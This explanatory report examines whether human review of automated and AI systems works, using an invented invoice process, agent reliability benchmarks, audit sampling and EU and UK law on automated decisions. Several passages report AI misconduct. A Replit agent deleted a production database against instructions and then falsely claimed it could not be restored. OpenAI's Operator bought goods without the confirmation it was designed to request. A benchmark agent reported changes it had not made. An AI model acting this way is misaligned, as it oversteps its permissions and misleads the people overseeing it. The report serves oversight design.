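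Higher degrees of automation improved performance while the system worked and harmed it when the system failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They measured it by ranking the results within each study and calculating Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased (−0.29).

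The effect was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, the averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The system in the invented L3 design chooses actions, since it approves most of the payments. If it stopped working for a week, clerks used to reviewing 2,000 invoices a month would suddenly have to decide on every invoice.

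A tau of −0.90 means that the ranking was very consistent, but it doesn't measure how much worse people performed. The meta-analysis used rankings because few of the studies reported the size of their effects. Only nine of the 18 studies measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and three of those nine found no effect from the degree of automation. Most of the 18 used students as participants.

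Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea under much more realistic conditions, with licensed crews carrying out operating procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an exchange with another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so designers should not deduce how people will perform in them from general experiments.

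Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study was not a proper test. The automation, a computerised guide to operating procedures, never failed. The "failure" was a plant valve that did not close, a problem the guide was meant to help with. The study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance for comparison. In the awareness test, operators had to say which readings mattered, which a well-trained operator may know without knowing their current values. But the operators' own ratings suggested that higher automation left them more out of touch.

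The first objection matters most for office work. More automation may well help a clerk who uses software to find a supplier's mistakes, since that clerk is in a similar position to the simulator crews, but the lumberjack effect describes the position of a clerk who has to notice the software's own mistakes. Many invoice processes involve both tasks, so the nuclear result does not show that handing over approvals is harmless. The result is still a fair reason for caution about applying laboratory results to experienced staff, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect in complex workplaces an open question.

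### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Reviewers can approve decisions so quickly that they have no realistic chance of finding an error. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim matched those on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

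At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At 58 seconds each, the time the invented L2 design allows for an invoice, they would have taken about 4,800 hours. A doctor can't read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so if the average is accurate, the reviews could have corrected very few of the system's mistakes. The average doesn't show how many mistakes there were, which depends on how good the list was.

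Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx used simple sorting technology and no AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care. But a patient whose insurer refuses to pay afterwards may still get the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the value of the review, since a doctor who does not open the file can't correct the mistakes of a fixed rule or a language model.

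Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors had not reviewed their claims individually. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit and allowed other parts to proceed. A ruling at that stage decides whether the allegations could support a case if true, so it did not settle whether the doctors had reviewed the claims individually.

A doctor had to sign every PxDx denial, so the unattended share of those denials would have been 0% when counted by case, however little the doctors read. That figure does not show whether such a signature is legally sufficient.

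### Approving less and interrupting more

Some people supervise AI by interrupting it instead of approving every action. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can let it run without asking. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

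Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

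The higher interruption rate is some evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, but it does not show that they catch as many errors as before. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, the category closest to catching a mistake. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

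The size of the change is also modest. Users who approve each action can stop any of them, while experienced users interrupt about one turn in eleven. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the result as more freedom without much more intervention. The two trends are averages for people with similar experience, so some may watch closely and interrupt often while others approve everything in advance and look away. The group with 750 sessions is also unusual, because it includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, who must have averaged about five sessions a day by mid-February.

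In data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One reason is that a long task can involve too many steps for anyone to approve individually. Both figures are probably too high, because a model classified the actions, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

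According to the August announcement of auto mode, however, users of the same product approved 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

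If users had been approving by reflex, those who turned approvals off gave up less protection than it seems. They may also have turned them off out of fatigue, whereas the February study emphasises growing trust. Both publications support asking users for fewer approvals, which suits a company that sells agents for long unattended work. That is a reason to want outside confirmation of the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

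Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests the software check did at least as well as the people. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which a model then graded, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of harm in ordinary use.

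Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a plan that would have worked. Still, people seem to engage more with a whole decision than with one of many small ones. In the hypothetical invoice process, the company might get more from its reviewers by asking them to approve every new supplier and change of bank details rather than every routine payment.

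Supervision by interruption also suits coding unusually well, because programmers can run the code, test it and compare it with an earlier version before releasing it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the shift away from approvals or change its form. For interruption to work in the invented invoice process, the company would need to delay payments and show the clerk which ones to examine.

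### How to tell whether review works

A company can use four fairly practical indicators to check whether its reviewers catch errors, rather than wait for a scandal or a lawsuit. Each indicator can mislead if the company relies on it alone.

| Indicator | What the company records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long the reviewer has each case open | An open case may mean a coffee break, and an average can hide batches |
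| Override rate | Share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes or refuses the system's result | Reviewers may override the wrong cases |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers find | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Authority to refuse | What happens to a case, and to the reviewer, after a refusal | Staff may have the authority in writing but avoid using it |

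Time per case is most useful for identifying approvals that were too quick to be proper checks. If a proper check means opening the invoice and the order, nobody can do it in two seconds, so the company can count the approvals that fall below a realistic minimum. The spread of times matters as well as the average. In the invented L2 design, an approver could spend five seconds on each of 9,000 invoices and almost nine minutes on each of the other 1,000, and the average would still be 58 seconds. That may be a sensible use of the time, but the 9,000 short reviews would add very little.

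The override rate becomes much more informative when the company also knows how many of the reviewed cases were wrong to begin with. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of cases they change, so:

Catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate among attended cases

In the invented L3 design, 8.4% of the reviewed invoices contain an error. If reviewers change or refuse only 3% of the invoices, they catch at most 36% of the errors. A higher override rate would not prove that they were catching more, since they could be changing correct invoices. To estimate the error rate, someone has to recheck a random sample of reviewed invoices without seeing what the first reviewer decided. The 3% refusal rate for permission requests in Claude Code doesn't allow a similar calculation, because nobody has published how many of the requests deserved refusal.

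A company that assigns cases at random can also compare its reviewers with one another. If one clerk overrides 8% of invoices and another 1%, they can't both be applying the right standard. The comparison doesn't show which of them is wrong, and it won't reveal a problem if all the clerks approve everything, because their override rates will match.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. In the invented process, someone could alter 50 invoices a month, for example by changing an amount or a digit in an account number, and make sure the system never pays the altered versions. If reviewers find 45 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. If they found nine of only ten planted errors, the range would be about 55% to almost 100%. A small team may therefore need to combine several months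 of results to tell a good catch rate from a mediocre one.

The planted errors should include convincing ones. If they are all misplaced decimal points, the result will be little evidence of whether reviewers can recognise a forged invoice. The person who plants them should also start with invoices that passed the automatic checks, because a human reviewer is the last chance to stop an error in those.

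Planting errors to measure review can also improve it, because reviewers see errors more often. In recent laboratory experiments, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers added known targets to the search and told them afterwards whether they had found those targets. The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of target added. A company that plants only duplicate invoices might therefore get very good at finding duplicates but remain poor at finding false account numbers. The measured catch rate may also be higher than the rate in months without planted errors, so it makes sense to keep planting them.

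Authority to refuse is harder to measure, but the company can count how many refused cases a manager later paid anyway, and how many of those payments turned out to be wrong. It can also ask reviewers whether they can see the original documents or only the system's summary, because a person who can't check a recommendation has no good grounds for rejecting it.

The way the work is set up can discourage refusals even when nobody forbids them. Suppose approving an invoice takes one click, while refusing it takes ten minutes because the approver must write an explanation and email the supplier. In the invented L2 design, an approver has 58 seconds per invoice, so a single refusal would use up the time for ten others. If the company also judges its clerks by how many invoices they clear, they have good reason to approve a doubtful one. The company can reduce that pressure by making refusal as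 quick as approval and passing the follow-up work to someone else.

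## What happens in the steps nobody watches

In the hypothetical L3 design, 8,000 invoices a month go from arrival to payment with no reviewer. If the company routes invoices by confidence, about 32 of those payments are wrong. Their cost depends largely on how far each mistake gets through the process before somebody finds it.

### How errors behave without a person between steps

A mistake in one step becomes the input to the next. Suppose a system misreads a digit in an invoice number. The duplicate check works correctly, but it searches for the wrong number and finds no earlier copy, so the company pays the same bill twice. A clerk between the two steps might have spotted the misread number.

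Small error rates compound across steps. If a process has ten steps, each is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, only 90.4% of cases come out correct (0.99^10). The invented system gets 98% of invoices right over nine steps, which would require about 99.8% accuracy at each step. With 99% accuracy per step, it would get about 865 of the 10,000 invoices wrong before any review.

Errors in different steps are rarely independent. One bad scan can spoil the amount, the supplier and the account code on the same invoice, so the same number of errors affects fewer invoices. Ten steps that are each 99% accurate could get anywhere from 90% to 99% of cases right, depending on how their errors overlap. A later step can also catch an earlier mistake, for example when a misread total doesn't match the order. A company will therefore learn more from checking finished cases than from multiplying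 the step accuracies a vendor advertises.

Errors also repeat. A clerk who misunderstands a discount gets only their own invoices wrong, but software can apply the same misunderstanding to every invoice of that kind. If a supplier changes its layout and the system starts reading the tax as the total, all that supplier's invoices may be wrong until someone intervenes. One correction then fixes the cause, and the company can search its records for the invoices already affected. AI agents can also handle the same task differently each time, which causes intermittent errors that are harder to trace.

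An unattended error continues until someone notices it, so the loss from a fault depends on time as well as accuracy:

Loss = cases per day × error rate × days until someone notices × loss per error × share the company cannot recover

Suppose an update to the invented system introduces a fault that sends 1% of unattended payments to the wrong account. The system makes 400 unattended payments each working day, so it misdirects four a day. The table is based on the assumption that each of these is worth £500 and that the money gets harder to recover with time.

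| Someone notices after (invented process) | Wrong payments | Value | Share recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 4 | £2,000 | 90% | £200 |
| 20 working days | 80 | £40,000 | 50% | £20,000 |
| 60 working days | 240 | £120,000 | 20% | £96,000 |

Noticing the fault after 20 days instead of one makes the loss 100 times as large, because the company makes more wrong payments and recovers less of each. Halving the fault rate would only halve the loss. The unattended share is 80% in every row.

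Zheng and colleagues point out that whether the company can reverse an action depends heavily on the application. They count an agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, but not its control commands to an industrial chemical process. A payment falls in between, since a bank may be able to recall it on the same day but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money. Holding payments overnight gives the company more time to undo them, if somebody uses that time to look for mistakes.

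### How reliable agents are on business tasks

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how often deployed agents go wrong. In their index of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers.

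For unattended work, the most relevant benchmarks run each task several times. An agent with a 60% average might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. A company could safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it always passes, but it couldn't rely on the second kind for any task.

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks from 2024, made this distinction prominent by counting how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. That model is now old. The benchmark has two successors: τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also take actions, and τ³-bench, which adds banking and voice.

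*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, describes a newer and larger test. Its benchmark has 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and uses tools that change a database, for example to refund part of an order or update a claim. Software then compares the final database with the correct one, and the agent fails if it missed a required change or made an extra one.

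Each model attempted each task 20 times. The table gives five of the strongest results.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

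Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed every time. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but is much more consistent. A company that ranked these models by average score would get the wrong order for unattended work.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures steadiness by dividing an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt by its average success rate on a single attempt. Li and colleagues estimate the chance of 20 successes in a row at 47.5% for Opus 5, 46.9% for Astra and 22.0% for Sol. The corresponding ratios are 0.71, 0.80 and 0.36. The ratio means little without the average, because an agent that passes one task every time and fails all the others would score a perfect 1.

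Success also depends on the type of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded on 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance tasks. Testing it on refunds would not have justified letting it handle insurance claims.

The simulated customers in this benchmark were cooperative and did not change their minds, so real customers could be harder to serve. The databases were also tiny, with at most 231 rows. On the other hand, the researchers counted technical faults such as a failed connection as failures, though a company might fix these by trying again. The scores are a reasonable guide to how consistent these models are, but not to the error rate of any particular company's process.

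Agents already struggled with business tasks in mid-2025, when the leading ones completed about 58% of tasks that took one exchange and 35% of those that took several on CRMArena-Pro, a Salesforce benchmark of sales and customer service work. Li and colleagues used different tasks, so comparing the two sets of scores does not measure progress.

### Failures that look like successes

Unattended errors matter more because agents often fail without stopping or raising an alarm. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that 81% ended normally after at least one action meant to change a record. In 43% of the failures, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for.

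In one case, an employee of the online bank had read-only access to an internal application and asked for permission to edit its records. The agent tried to grant the access, but the tool returned an error because he already had an account there. The agent told him it had updated his access, but it had changed nothing and had not created the support ticket that the policy required. The employee would probably have found out the next time he tried to edit a record. A supplier whose details the system changed by mistake might not find out until a payment failed to arrive.

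A count of unattended cases would include that request, and so would a containment rate.

On average, about 80% of failures involved an error message or failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. A simple safeguard would be to escalate any case with an unresolved error in its log, but the software would have to tell resolved errors from unresolved ones. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per attempt across successes and failures, so escalating every case with an error could send people many cases that the agent had handled correctly.

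### Whether reliability is improving

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They separate reliability from accuracy and divide reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong).

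The score for consistency of outcome comes from five runs of each task. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes four times out of five scores 0.36.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. It rose moderately on airline customer service tasks from τ-bench and very little on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. In an office, an agent could keep working through a database outage and then mishandle a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

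In the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a small number of very harmful failures. That is a good reason to report an invoice process's largest wrong payments separately from its error rate.

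The airline results cover only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24 of the original 50. The study also predates some of the more reliable models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks on every attempt, and Opus 5 passed 241 on every attempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed fewer than GPT-5.4, so a newer version is not necessarily more reliable.

Some kinds of decision remain very difficult for agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analytical tasks, sorted into go, divert and stop groups. In one group, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent achieved this on 11% of tasks.

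The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as a floor plan or an advertisement, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at launch completed 2.5% of them to that standard, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Much of the work is visual design, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would process invoices.

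In the index, projects that take people longer don't fail more often, because some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, are hard for AI, while some long ones are easy. If every extra step added the same risk, the longer projects should fail more. Multiplying step accuracies can show how errors compound in a chain of steps, but a company can't use the length of a task to predict its error rate.

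### Checking unattended cases afterwards

An audit sample is a random set of unattended cases that a person checks later. Short of reviewing every case, it is the most direct way to estimate how many errors went undetected.

A process that makes errors can still produce a sample without any. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 invoices contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In the invented process, up to 80 of the 8,000 unattended payments each month could still be wrong.

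| Invoices checked, invented process | Upper limit if none is wrong | Bad payments that limit allows | Chance of finding none if the true rate is 0.4% | Time at 4.8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 | 67% | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 80 | 30% | 24 hours |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 16 | 0.2% | 120 hours |

The invented system's selective risk, or true error rate, is 0.4%, so a monthly audit of 300 invoices would find no errors in about three months out of ten. A manager could easily take such a month as evidence that the system had stopped making mistakes.

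Checking the 1,500 invoices needed to show that the error rate is no higher than 0.2% would take three-quarters of a full-time job. A good system could still fail the test, because even if only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of 1,500 would contain no errors just 22% of the time. The company can instead combine five monthly samples of 300, provided that the system and the mix of invoices have not changed.

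The upper limit rises with each error found in the sample. One error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%, or 126 bad payments in the hypothetical process, and two errors raise it to 2.1%, or 168.

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only half of them could find nothing in 300 invoices even if as many as 160 of the 8,000 payments were wrong. A company should therefore test its auditors with planted errors, just as it tests its approvers.

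The same rule applies to benchmarks. A model that passes a task 20 times in a row could still fail it up to 14% of the time. Even the 241 tasks that Opus 5 always passed are weak evidence that it is reliable enough for a process where the company can tolerate errors in only a fraction of 1% of cases.

**Sampling by risk.** A simple random sample consists mostly of small invoices. When the invented company routes invoices only by confidence, about 800 of its 1,000 largest are unattended, and a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them. If all 30 were correct, up to 10% of the 800, or 80 payments, could still be wrong.

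The company could instead check 150 large invoices and 150 smaller ones. Finding no errors would put the upper limit at 16 large payments and 144 smaller ones, compared with 80 of each under simple random sampling. This is usually worthwhile because a large invoice is worth on average 21 times as much as a smaller one. To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each group by its real size. Financial auditors use a standard version of this method called monetary unit sampling, in which every pound has the same chance of selection.

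Value is only one measure of possible loss, so small payments that follow a change of bank details deserve extra checks too.

When a company samples affects the result as much as how many items it samples. Suppose the invented company checks 15 unattended invoices each working day instead of 300 at the end of the month. A fault that affects 1% of payments would first appear in the sample after about seven working days on average. By then, the system would have made about 27 wrong payments. The company does the same amount of checking but has a better chance of recovering the money.

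Automated checks by AI could make audits much cheaper. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, building an AI judge and adjusting it until its results for four earlier models agreed with those of human judges. The AI judge then overestimated the success rates of two newer models. It put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

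One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model, which was crude. An auditor had to open the 3D model to notice, and the AI judge could not operate the design software reliably. An automated auditor might do better with invoices, which are easier to check than 3D models. Still, the result is a warning against trusting an automated auditor after a change of AI model without new human checks. The judge did rank the AI models correctly, so a company might still use one to choose which cases a person should examine.

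### When to raise or lower a tier

Few companies publish the evidence they require before an AI system may work alone, but AT&T has described at least part of its rule. In *AT&T uses agentic AI to reinvent business processes from the ground up*, Gillin (2026) reports that every new workflow starts with human oversight. Agents can operate on their own only when their accuracy reaches the "mid- to high 90% range" and the risk is acceptable. AT&T then monitors them for declining performance. Its platform handles more than a million transactions a month, many of them autonomously.

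The rule sensibly has the company collect evidence before it removes the person, but the published version doesn't define accuracy or acceptable risk. If the figure were 97% per transaction, a million unattended transactions would contain 30,000 errors. If it were 97% per step, a ten-step process would get only about 74% of cases right, assuming independent errors. Those errors might be trivial and easy to correct, so the missing definition of acceptable risk matters more than the percentage.

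Zheng and colleagues describe a similar progression at ExxonMobil. A system can begin by giving advice, gain permission to act under supervision once staff trust it and can reliably undo its work, and go back to giving advice if conditions change. They set no numerical thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, with stricter requirements where no person reviews the output. They also warn that developers could aim for the scores without fixing the underlying problems.

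A usable rule needs numbers that the company chooses in advance. For the invented company's move from L2 to L3, it might require the following:

| Evidence | Test in the invented process | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trial beside people | For a month, the system records its decision on every invoice while clerks decide without seeing it | The clerks and the system may make the same mistake |
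| An audited error rate | No more than eight errors in 1,500 randomly chosen invoices that the system would have approved alone, which puts the rate below 1% | The result applies only to that system and mix of invoices |
| A tested rollback | Staff recall a batch of test payments and record how much comes back, and how quickly | Recovering money from a fraudster is much harder |

Clerks should not see the system's decision during the trial, because automation bias would make them agree with it more often and the system would look more accurate than it is. Someone also has to check a sample of the invoices on which the clerks and the system agree, since both could be wrong.

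Lowering the tier should require less evidence than raising it, because waiting too long to lower it leaves a fault running, while an unnecessary return to L2 takes up staff time. A new model should trigger a return to closer review because the audits covered the old one. New types of case should also trigger closer review, at least of those cases. The invented company could keep paying its established suppliers automatically while people approve invoices from a new country.

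The monthly audit can supply another trigger. A sample of 300 would contain four or more errors only about 3% of the time at an error rate of 0.4%, but about 85% of the time at 2%. Returning the process to L2 after four or more errors would therefore cause few false alarms and catch most large deteriorations within about a month, though it would often miss a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%.

A rise in complaints is a useful warning, but complaints come late and cover only some errors. A supplier will eventually call about a missed payment but may not mention a duplicate one.

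The company also needs enough staff to return to a lower tier. If the invented company returned to L2 without hiring anyone, its one full-time reviewer would again have 58 seconds for each invoice. A company that cuts its staff after raising the tier may have too few people to review the work properly if it lowers the tier again.

### Three failures from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding company, when the agent deleted a production database. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then wrote, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated its test and live databases. Rabanser and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of an agent that seemed capable in testing and failed in use.

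The share of unattended steps would not have revealed the risk, because the deletion was a tiny part of many days of work and each step counts the same, whether it deletes live data or saves a file. A list of permitted actions would have been far more informative, since it would have shown that the agent could still delete live data despite the written instruction.

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking. The loss was small, but a business that lets an agent order supplies relies on the same kind of control.

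The share of unattended steps could have helped here if the company had calculated it from recorded approvals, because one purchase had none. A share based on the design would have counted every purchase as attended, since the design required approval. A single missing approval will hardly change the percentage, so for consequential steps the company should compare the two counts of attended steps and investigate each difference.

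In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that its assessment had not properly considered all relevant business factors.

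The bank misjudged how much work remained for people, and relying on the unattended share could have made the error worse. If the invented company's invoices rose from 10,000 to 15,000 a month and its unattended share rose from 80% to 85%, people would have to handle 2,250 invoices a month instead of 2,000, even though someone looking only at the percentage might conclude that the company needed fewer staff. To decide how many jobs it could cut, the bank would have done better to look at how many cases reach people and how long those cases wait.

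## What the law accepts as human involvement

The main European rules on automated decisions apply to individual decisions, so the percentage of unattended steps in a whole process is little help to someone who has lost a loan or a job through one decision in it. Suppose bank staff collect an applicant's documents, phone her employer, enter the data and post the letter, but software alone decides to refuse the loan. The refusal can count as a fully automated decision even though people did most of the steps.

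Conversely, the invented L3 invoice process could leave 97% of its steps unattended without making any decision the rules cover, because they protect individuals and normally don't apply to paying a limited company's bill. But if the same system could also block self-employed suppliers it suspected of fraud, five blocks a month would be about 0.005% of its steps, and each could cut off somebody's income.

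### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, listed three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

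Article 22 describes a "right", but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The company has to show which exception an unattended decision falls under. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

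A decision that a human signs can still fall under the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review".

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this prohibition between 2018 and 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. CNIL, the French authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions were automated because no person took part in them, and that they affected drivers significantly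 because a blocked driver can't earn money.

Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling by October 2026. As Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denies the regulator's finding that software permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

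A review before permanent deactivation may well keep that decision outside Article 22, but it does not exempt the earlier suspension, which has already cost the driver income. For the same reason, a company that checks an audit sample at the end of the month has not involved a person in the decisions it made during the month. Article 22 sets no minimum number of cases, though the number of drivers may be a good argument about the size of the fine.

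### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

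The CJEU ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that consumers would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacked the information.

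The ruling left OQ's own dispute to the German court, which still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*).

The court's reasoning could also apply to an L2 process whose approver nearly always agrees with the system. The system's recommendation could be the decision, and the approver's click would merely carry it out. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took roughly this view on the day of the judgment. According to DataGuidance, his office said that computer-generated suggestions could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role in the outcome.

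However, the judgment deals with a chain of separate organisations. An L2 system and its approver usually belong to the same company, which should be able to explain the recommendation, so the gap that worried the judges may not exist. Lawyers in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* read the ruling more broadly. They take it to mean that human involvement at the banks did not matter because the banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. That goes a little further than the judgment, which never examined what the banks' employees did. The narrower reading may not help a company much, because an approver who never weighs anything up would still be giving only a token review.

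How the company measures "nearly always" also matters. The German court's finding concerned applicants with low scores, so the company should measure how often people accept the system's refusals. Suppose that every supplier in the invented L2 design is self-employed, and that the system recommends refusing 300 of the 10,000 invoices. An approver who agrees with 97% of all the recommendations might have accepted all 300 refusals or overturned every one. Only an approver who accepted them all resembles the banks in the SCHUFA case.

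An approver who always agrees with the system isn't necessarily passive. The invented system gets 98% of invoices right, so a perfect approver would agree with it 98% of the time. A regulator would need other evidence, such as the time spent on each case, to tell a careful approver from a careless one. An average of 1.2 seconds, which ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, would be very hard to defend.

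### The UK test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

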